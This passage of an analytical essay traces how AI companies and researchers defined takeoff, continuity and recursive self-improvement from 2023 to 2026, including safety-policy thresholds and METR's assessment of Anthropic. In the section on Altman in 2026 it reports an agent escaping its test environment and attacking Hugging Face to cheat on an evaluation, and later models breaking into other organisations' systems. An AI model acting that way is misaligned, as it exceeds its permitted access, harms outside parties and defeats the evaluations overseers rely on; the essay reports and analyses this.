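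Gradual releases help the public adapt, but Soares objects that they don't make the underlying progress gradual. A company can release slightly more capable models every few months while its unreleased models improve suddenly.

### "Fast" grows from days to years

When Fridman brought up fast takeoff in March 2023, Altman added "Like in days." While explaining the four combinations, he contrasted a takeoff of one year with one of ten, then said the contrast could also be between one year and five. He said he was very afraid of fast takeoffs.

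In January 2025, Sam Altman said a fast takeoff seemed more possible than he had thought a couple of years earlier, and described it as taking "a small number of years" rather than a decade. The remark spread mostly as a short clip, probably from an interview with the psychologist Adam Grant, which TED's *Sam Altman on the future of AI and humanity* (2025) dates to 7 January.

A three-year takeoff is very slow compared with one that takes days, and it falls midway between the one year and five years that Altman gave as alternatives. By the wording of January 2025, it's fast. Altman could have expected three years all along and still moved from predicting a slow takeoff to predicting a fast one. He may have changed his mind, but we can't tell from the label, and he gave no earlier number to compare.

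### OpenAI's continuous world

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* stated that the company used to see AGI as "a discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It said the company now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

OpenAI based its release policy on this. If AI progress is discontinuous, it reasoned, a company can prepare for the sudden jump only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. If progress is continuous, a company can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

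That step assumes that researchers can learn from each system quickly enough for the lessons to apply to later ones. Suppose AI ability doubles smoothly every month, and researchers need six months to learn the lessons of a given system. By then, the newest system is 64 times as capable as the one they studied, and the lessons may be useless even though progress was continuous. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz made the related objection that precautions can stop working when a new model differs in some important way from the last.

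OpenAI also wrote that it expected AGI's transformative impact to start "within a few years" and that the world afterwards would probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a writer at MIRI, compares the two statements and calls them "doublespeak". Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend of past data. If OpenAI meant "continuous" in that sense, being able to predict the upheaval wouldn't make it any safer. If it meant "slow and gradual", it was contradicting its forecast of centuries of change in a few years. The response is right about the gap between the statements, but "doublespeak" implies intent, and OpenAI may just have used a confusing word carelessly.

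OpenAI's view had also changed well before The Decoder reported in 2025 that the company was significantly revising it. Two years earlier, *Planning for AGI and beyond* had called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and Altman had told Loizos to expect a more gradual transition than people think. The example from 2019 is doubtful too. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, replied that the company had released GPT-2 in stages, and so was already using the step-by-step approach that it now presented as a later discovery.

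### The takeoff that had already started

In *The Gentle Singularity*, dated 10 June 2025, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." OpenAI had defined takeoff in 2023 as the period from the first AGI to its successors. By that definition takeoff could not have started, because the same essay described AI in 2025 only as "something close to AGI".

He seems to have moved the starting point to when AI helps people build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and conceded that it wasn't the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. His only evidence was that scientists had told him AI made them two or three times as productive. He also argued that progress will be very different if AI can do a decade of research in a year or a month, and if robots can build more robots.

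Altman wrote that living through exponential progress will probably feel manageable because it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is correct for a true exponential. If something doubles every year, the next five years add 31 times the present level, while the last five added less than the present level, and this holds at every date. It stops holding if a loop shortens the doubling time, as in the k = 2 case of Good's loop. Altman predicts such loops in the same essay, but bases his reassurance on a curve with a constant doubling time.

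In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but complained that he was trying to convince readers everything would be fine when the default was the opposite. Fortune (2025) described the "event horizon" as the point at which AI begins to improve itself and reported that new research suggested Altman might be right. That is a stronger claim than Altman made in his essay, which described only a "larval" form of self-improvement.

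### Two schools of thought

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) no longer uses the forum words "takeoff" or "timeline", although it covers both subjects. It describes two schools of thought. In one, AI is a "normal technology" that spreads like the printing press or the internet and leaves people time to adapt. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen.

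OpenAI proposed a different policy for each school of thought. For AI at about the current level, it wanted minimal new regulation and no patchwork of rules from fifty American states. If superintelligence came quickly, it didn't expect ordinary regulation to achieve much, and proposed working closely with the executive branches of several governments. It didn't say how likely each school was to be right, or what evidence should lead governments to switch from one policy to the other. This is a serious omission because the two schools call for such different treatment.

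OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It also suggested that the whole field might need to slow down as it got closer to recursive self-improvement, and predicted that daily life would "still feel surprisingly constant".

### Altman in 2026

In February 2026 Altman told an audience in India that takeoff would be faster than he had "originally thought", which he found stressful. He didn't say how long he had originally expected it to last. He had been discussing a safety researcher's resignation from Anthropic, and agreed that the world wasn't prepared. He added that AGI was "pretty close". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* gives the video timestamp for his remark about takeoff.

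On the same trip he said change would come more slowly than some people in the industry predict, because societies have inertia (Northeast Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*). The two statements are compatible if the first is about what AI can do and the second is about how soon people use it.

In July, Altman went further, saying on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, connected the remark with an incident the week before, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The analyst Brian Jackson disagreed that this was the singularity, because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. He would expect the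 singularity to involve an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself.

Jackson at least said what was missing. Altman's version of the singularity is compatible with people staying in control and ordinary life carrying on, so it's hard to think of anything in July 2026 that would have been evidence against it. Vinge's version required greater-than-human intelligence and a future that people could no longer foresee.

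Then Altman said in a podcast that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) dates the podcast to 23 August. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* treated the remark as backtracking, but in context he was talking more narrowly about how soon AI would disrupt businesses. The host, David Senra, had quoted the head of Shopify, Tobi Lütke, who called 2026 the year when every business would be up for grabs. Altman thought this was true of many software businesses, but not of every business. He had expected rapid disruption after GPT-4 in 2023, but it hadn't come, because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way.

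So "timelines" here meant dates for adoption by businesses and customers. Weeks earlier Altman had said on another podcast that AGI was very close, and he didn't retract that when he spoke to Senra. A reader who took his sentence about timelines as a forecast about AGI would have got nearly the opposite of his view. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* noted that he didn't say how far out the dates now were or which of OpenAI's forecasts had been wrong.

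He was also grateful for the inertia, since it would make the transition "smoother and slower". In 2023 OpenAI's release policy was supposed to make the transition smooth, but by 2026 the smoothness came from customers being slow to change their habits.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on technical AGI safety assumes "approximate continuity", according to *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of the paper. This means that general AI ability will not make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort also rise without jumps. Because the assumption relates progress to these inputs rather than to time, it allows very fast progress if AI researchers keep adding to the effort.

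DeepMind's researchers thought it possible that AI work on software would make growth faster than exponential, though they found the evidence inconclusive. They warned that people might then have very little time to notice and react to problems, and concluded that AI would have to speed up safety work as well. They were highly uncertain about timelines but found it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030. A month earlier, OpenAI had used the idea that AI progress is continuous to argue for releasing systems.

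Anthropic built its first public strategy around uncertainty about how hard it would be to make AI safe, rather than the uncertainty about takeoff speed in Altman's footnote. In its core views on AI safety, published in March 2023, Anthropic expected AI to have a very large impact, possibly within a decade, and planned for cases in which making AI safe proved easy, hard or practically impossible.

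In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can use everything a person doing digital work can use, and can work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks. Anthropic used the date as a deadline for the government, which it asked to test models for security risks, tighten controls on chip exports and help build far more power supply. Because it wanted these measures soon, Anthropic had a reason to name an early date. But it also took a risk that OpenAI avoided, since anyone will be able to check whether the forecast was right.

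Mark Zuckerberg's letter on superintelligence, published on 30 July 2025, made the vaguest claim of the three. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", slowly for now, and that superintelligence was in sight. He gave no measurement of the improvement, but used the claim to introduce Meta's plan to build a "personal superintelligence" for everyone and to call the rest of the decade decisive. In *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, the pseudonymous blogger prinz (2026) thought others had "mindlessly copied" Altman's ideas and gave Zuckerberg as an example. The letter came seven weeks after Altman's essay, but Meta could have noticed the improvement in its systems independently.

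### Did companies bend the words or change their minds?

The case that OpenAI bent the words is that its conclusions suited its business. In 2023 it said short timelines were safer, which suited a company trying to build AGI quickly. In March 2025 it said progress was continuous, so releasing products helped safety. In November it argued that current AI was a normal technology that needed little new regulation. The Decoder remarked that the continuous view fitted OpenAI's commercial strategy. It also relayed a report that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI partly by profits of at least $100 billion, a test unlikely to have come from a forum. MIRI's writer thought OpenAI needed to have changed its mind about something, because its later decisions would have been wrong by its earlier views.

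OpenAI's leaders arguably learned from events. AI became useful in steps, from GPT-3 through ChatGPT to systems that could do research, and hundreds of millions of people adapted without a catastrophe. AI then began to speed up its own development. By February 2026 OpenAI reported that its coding model Codex 5.3 had helped develop itself, which is a good reason to expect a faster takeoff. Altman also admitted an error when he said the economy had moved more slowly than he expected.

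Altman's turn towards "fast" is the best evidence against deliberate spin. He had written that a slower takeoff is safer, so he gained little by announcing that it would be faster than he had thought. However, OpenAI's plan didn't visibly change. It had favoured short timelines because they were supposed to bring a slow takeoff, but Altman didn't reconsider them when he stopped expecting a takeoff as slow as he had hoped. OpenAI did slow work on its Astra model in August 2026, but only after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In September, *An Alien Mind*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), called for wider slowdowns. Altman and his colleagues probably did change their views in response to evidence about speed, but their public statements are too imprecise to show by how much. For three years the company drew much the same conclusion whichever word it used for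 takeoff speed.

| Document or remark | Date | Word | Meaning | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond* | February 2023 | slow takeoff | a longer passage from the first AGI to its successors; no duration | early AGI followed by superintelligence within weeks would refute the claim that short timelines slow takeoff |
| Altman to Fridman | March 2023 | fast takeoff | days, then one year | nothing; he was defining a term |
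| Altman, TED (probably) | January 2025 | fast takeoff | a small number of years | a takeoff lasting a decade, once someone fixes its start and end |
| Anthropic's White House submission | March 2025 | powerful AI | Nobel-level ability across most fields, with long independent work | no such system by spring 2027 |
| OpenAI, on safety and alignment | March 2025 | continuous | AGI is one point in a series of systems | a new system far above the trend of earlier ones |
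| Google DeepMind's safety paper | April 2025 | approximate continuity | no large jumps without jumps in computing power or research effort | a large jump from a small increase in either |
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | June 2025 | takeoff has started | AI tools help people to build better AI | evidence that the tools don't speed up AI research |
| Meta's superintelligence letter | July 2025 | improving themselves | slow gains that Meta did not measure publicly | internal records showing no gain |
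| OpenAI, *AI progress and recommendations* | November 2025 | two schools of thought | ordinary adoption, or change at unprecedented speed | nothing, since OpenAI chose neither; its dated forecasts can fail |
| Altman in India, The Decoder | February 2026 | faster takeoff | quicker than he originally thought | nothing, without the original figure |
| Altman on *Relentless*, Quiroz-Gutierrez | July 2026 | in the singularity | great change while daily life goes on | nothing he specified |
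| Altman to Senra, The Next Web | August 2026 | timelines | how soon businesses and customers adopt AI | AI-based rivals quickly displacing established firms in most industries |

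## Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion in company statements

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) first meant an AI redesigning its own thinking. In company documents from 2026 it usually means AI systems building the next AI systems, and the companies differ on whether people can still be involved.

Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* describes a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Sources date the work to either 2002, when Yudkowsky put it online, or 2007, when it appeared in print as a chapter in a book on artificial general intelligence. Lambert (2026), an AI researcher, uses the later date in the sceptical essay *Lossy self-improvement*.

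Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would gain from working on itself only once it had some intelligence to work with, and that true recursive self-improvement would come later still, after it understood itself well. In a December 2008 post, during his debate with Hanson, he wrote that recursion happens when you give an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms".

Yudkowsky's AI would redesign itself to get better at finding improvements. An optimising compiler, by contrast, rewrites programs so that they run faster. If it compiles itself, it runs faster too, but it still makes the same improvements as before, so compiling itself again gains nothing.

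### From one mind to a series of models

The idea of an AI rewriting its own code doesn't fit language models well. A model's way of thinking comes from billions of numbers set during training, rather than from hand-written code that it could open and edit. It can help write the training software, run experiments and check the results, but the company then trains a new model and leaves the old one unchanged.

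In company statements, the "self" in self-improvement came to mean a series of models, or even the whole company that makes them. This shift is technically justified, but it also changes the risk. A single mind that rewrites itself might try to keep its goals, whereas a model that builds a successor could pass on its faults or add new ones, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Short definitions of the new sense vary widely. The programmer Simon Willison, who has a tag for RSI on his blog, explains it as "when AI systems help train their successors" (Willison, 2026). The Information, a technology news site, describes it as models creating the next generation of AI "without human involvement". RSI has been happening for some time by Willison's definition but hasn't started by The Information's.

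### Thresholds for automated research

When AI companies wrote their safety frameworks, which set out the model abilities that call for stronger precautions, they had to define recursive self-improvement in a way they could check. They mostly asked how much of the work of AI research a model could do, or how much it sped up that research.

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold several times. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says it split the threshold into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

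Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which AI improves.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold:

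- Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than about five times the cost.
- There is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect twice the rate of progress, compared both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

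A footnote explains what doubling the rate of progress means. If, in a normal year, computing power for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to provide the other factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. In the simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so making algorithmic progress three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only 1.4 and overall progress by about 1.2. The two readings of Anthropic's February wording therefore differ greatly.

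OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different thresholds for AI that can improve AI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a "critical" level for a model capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one level for AI that has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, with no figure given, and another for AI that could do all the work of any Google team working on improving AI, at a similar cost.

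A company could still need all its researchers while its models improve three times as fast as before, largely because of AI. Such a company would have passed Anthropic's threshold and DeepMind's level for acceleration, but not DeepMind's level for automation, and it would be well short of OpenAI's fivefold test.

Anthropic promises to keep and analyse records of all critical development work, examine its models for misalignment, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It doesn't commit to stopping if it reaches the threshold. It lists stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them alone.

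### Anthropic's essay of June 2026

Anthropic used the phrase "intelligence explosion" in a research agenda in May 2026. A month later it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement (RSI) by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. They define RSI as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They write that this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark said that each Claude might build the next.

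Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The essay's introduction instead compares this with 2021 to 2025, a stronger claim because output had already started to rise in 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

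Even a real eightfold gain in coding speed would speed up an engineer's whole job much less. If she spends half her time writing code and starts writing it eight times as fast, she finishes her work only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic cites this principle, known as Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. The company has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

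The essay describes a test that Anthropic runs on each new model, in which Claude must speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real speed-up in training, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

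In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for roughly $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring. Their method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

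Anthropic also looked for signs of judgement by taking 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction and asking various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude seems much better at catching a researcher's mistakes than at improving on good decisions.

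Favaro and Clark then describe three possible futures:

- AI progress stalls, because of limits in the models or a shortage of chips and power, but today's AI still spreads through the economy. They think this unlikely.
- AI does much of the development work and the gains in efficiency compound, while people keep choosing the direction of research and judging the results. They think the evidence points to this one.
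- AI systems build their successors by themselves, and the availability of computing power mostly determines how fast AI improves. People turn to overseeing and checking the work.

They apply the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) only to the third future, although gains compound in the second as well. So in this essay, RSI requires that AI no longer needs people to do the work. The term would cover a model designing its successor alone, even if the successor was only slightly better, but not people and AI together doubling the pace of progress every six months.

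Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow down or pause the most advanced AI development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

### "The new AGI"

The essay made RSI a fashionable term. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected the reactions. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in existing systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an RSI laboratory. Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, thought RSI would take longer to reach than Anthropic expected. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and computing power. Ethan Mollick saw some marketing in the essay as well as "a lot of very sincere beliefs". DeepLearning.AI itself thought that true RSI was distant and that Anthropic's suggestion of a pause was a bad idea.

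The Information reported that Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million and Inherent $50 million, both to pursue self-improving AI. Ricursive, which makes AI tools for designing chips, had raised $300 million. OpenAI had sponsored a conference on recursive self-improvement in San Francisco, and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended.

Six months before the essay, two Meta researchers had argued that self-improvement was the wrong goal. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) proposed "co-improvement", in which developers would train AI to do research together with people, from the first ideas to the experiments. They thought this would be safer and easier to achieve than self-improvement. Their proposal closely resembles Anthropic's second future, except that Weston and Foerster treat human involvement as a goal,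 while Anthropic describes it as a stage that may not last.

### OpenAI in September 2026

OpenAI published two posts about recursive self-improvement (RSI) on 6 September. Willison wrote, "Apparently today is RSI day at OpenAI," and thought the term was "their new AGI". He noticed that one of the posts, *Research acceleration* (2026), doesn't spell out the abbreviation. The post doesn't define the term either, though phrases such as "full RSI" and "progress toward RSI" suggest that OpenAI thinks of it as a matter of degree.

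OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

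That ratio counts hours of running time, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends a day making a discovery. OpenAI's other figures show that people still guide the agents a lot. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents produced. OpenAI also said that the rising number of experiments per researcher was partly due to its growing supply of computing power.

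OpenAI wrote that people still set its priorities, judge ideas and decide whether to scale up a system. It admitted it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", and wanted governments to require companies to publicly track their progress towards RSI.

The other post, the essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes RSI as machine intelligence playing a growing role in developing itself and the hardware it runs on. He thinks the hardest part of automating AI research will be keeping people involved as the systems keep improving. Under Anthropic's definition, keeping people involved nearly contradicts RSI, because once AI designs its successor fully autonomously, people can at most oversee the work. The future Pachocki hopes for is more like Anthropic's second future than its third.

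This could cause trouble if the two companies ever discussed a limit on RSI. OpenAI could agree never to let AI work without people in the process and still say it was pursuing RSI, whereas Anthropic would describe the same commitment as giving up RSI. Pachocki doubts that researchers collectively should greatly accelerate AI research. But he writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards RSI because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, and that it has put off making its models better at mathematics partly for this reason.

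### Years of progress in months

Fortune (2026), in its account of OpenAI's post, wrote that many safety experts fear RSI could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly outpace people's ability to control them. This definition includes loss of control, which Good's original idea did not, since he hoped the machine might be docile.

On 28 September the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which defines an intelligence explosion by its speed alone, as years of AI progress in months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Pachocki and Clark, whose companies use "RSI" differently.

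Only thousands of people do research on the most advanced AI, according to GovAI's paper. Once AI can do their work, the paper argues, companies can run many copies in parallel, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers, who then help build better AI researchers. The paper says preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate. It says an intelligence explosion could lead to loss of human control, conflict between countries, or a dangerous concentration of power.

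The definition is easier to test than Good's, but fairly hard to meet. Doubling the pace would produce two years of progress in one year, which is too slow to qualify. Three years of progress in six months would need a sixfold pace. The definition also covers some cases that Good's leaves out. If automation made progress six times as fast for half a year and good ideas then ran out, that would count as years of progress in months, even though improvements had stopped leading to further improvements.

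### Four ways to tell the definitions apart

Most of these uses differ in what improves, whether people stay involved, whether each gain has to make the next one easier or larger, and how anyone would measure the improvement.

| Source | What improves | People | Must gains compound? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | one AI's own thinking | the AI does the redesign | yes, for a runaway | none |
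| Anthropic, safety policy | the company's AI research | may stay | yes, if it crosses by acceleration | all researchers replaceable, or twice the rate of progress |
| Anthropic, June essay | each model's successor | no longer needed to design or build it | no | full autonomy, with no test named |
| Pachocki | machine intelligence and its hardware | should stay | not stated | none |
| GovAI | AI research in general | may lose oversight | expected but not required | years of earlier progress per few months |
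| Lambert | AI in a closed loop | outside the loop | yes | none |

Only two rows in the table include a number, and both numbers measure speed. People outside the self-improvement loop can roughly measure the pace of AI progress, but nobody has a good test for whether a system could improve itself without people.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, after studying these questions more closely than any other outside group had. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing.

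The published evidence rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

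METR based much of its confidence on evidence that the public can't see. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) left out this limit and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

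Anthropic is very close to its own threshold and may have crossed it. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report.

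"Less than two" was accurate but less informative than "about two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

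The wording of the policy favours her. Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling, and automation only has to be *plausibly* a substantial cause. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration easily meets the second condition. But the central estimate of 1.9 is slightly under two and the interval starts at 1.5, so the published data alone don't settle the question. Someone could still defend saying "not yet", although not for much longer if the trend continues.

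The other definitions are easier to apply. Anthropic's research as a whole improved, with people directing it. No AI redesigned its own thinking, as Yudkowsky had imagined, or built a successor alone, as the June essay's definition requires. Progress at twice the old pace is also too slow to count as an intelligence explosion under GovAI's definition. But Claude played a growing role in developing its later versions, so by Pachocki's or Willison's description, RSI was well under way.

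METR's evidence on whether progress compounds is incomplete. A year at twice the old pace could reflect a one-time increase in speed rather than continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

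Cotra argues that compounding is probably happening already. She estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress through better algorithms would at first take four to nine times as much research labour. Researchers would then use up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI would have to help more and more to keep up the new pace. She puts the help needed today at about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. That is close to the factor of 12 in the informal staff polls.

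### Does friction break the loop?

Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but doubts that this leads to a fast takeoff. He thinks RSI depends on three assumptions: that models can keep improving themselves, that each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three, and calls the result "lossy self-improvement". He thinks people will look back and see progress that was closer to linear than exponential, which corresponds to a k near zero in the equation for Good's loop.

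Lambert argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last few percent of performance without making the model worse at other things. He also borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

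Lambert wrote this in March 2026, before METR's assessment. A doubled pace fits poorly with his expectation of nearly linear progress, but METR measured the kind of well-specified work on which he expected AI to do well. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work also suggests that a benchmark index may overstate how much the models have improved at research. Anthropic's redacted evidence might resolve this doubt, but outsiders can't check it.

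### Did the companies change the definition?

Another complaint is that companies took "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), a term for a machine that redesigns itself, and applied it to engineers using coding assistants, which makes productivity gains sound like the start of an intelligence explosion. DeepLearning.AI reported that many observers saw a big difference between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that run the whole process. The start-ups that raised money with the term had an obvious reason to blur that difference. OpenAI's phrase "early signs" of RSI also blurs it, since a company could say the same of almost any useful programming tool.

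The charge fits Anthropic's essay less well, because the essay defines recursive self-improvement strictly and says plainly that the company hasn't achieved it. Yudkowsky himself expected a long period of self-improvement with limited benefits before the truly recursive kind began. His original text therefore gives some support to people who see self-improvement as a single process with stages.

A simple calculation shows why the early stages might matter even though they look unimpressive. GovAI reports that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Suppose, for simplicity, that this work no longer takes any human time and that the rest takes as long as ever. The effect on the pace of the whole then depends very unevenly on the share that AI does:

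| Share of the work AI does alone | Pace of the whole |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times |
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising AI's share of the work from 1% to 26% increases the pace by about a third, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the pace by ten. In practice, shortages of computing power would limit the pace shown in the last rows. AI also speeds up the work that people still do, which is one way the real pace could double at a share of 26%. So the process can be continuous and still feel like two different processes, and a definition that requires full autonomy would provide a warning very late. In May, METR (2026) had made a related criticism of Anthropic's previous risk report, saying that its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

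If companies call every stage "RSI" (recursive self-improvement), readers can't tell which stage a company has reached. Anthropic's safety policy is clearer because it specifies a rate of progress, and OpenAI could do the same by saying how much faster its models are improving.

Later measurements could also help settle the argument between Lambert and Cotra. If Anthropic's models keep improving at about twice the old pace through 2027, progress will be faster but still linear, much as Lambert would expect, although Cotra could reply that sustaining that pace took more and more help from AI. If the pace reaches four and then eight times the old one, the gains are compounding, whether or not humans are still involved in the research.

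## The words in Congress, the White House and regulation

"Takeoff" is common in AI companies' strategy documents, but nobody used it in four records of testimony to the US Congress from 2023 to 2026. Witnesses in three of the four described AI systems building better AI systems without calling it takeoff.

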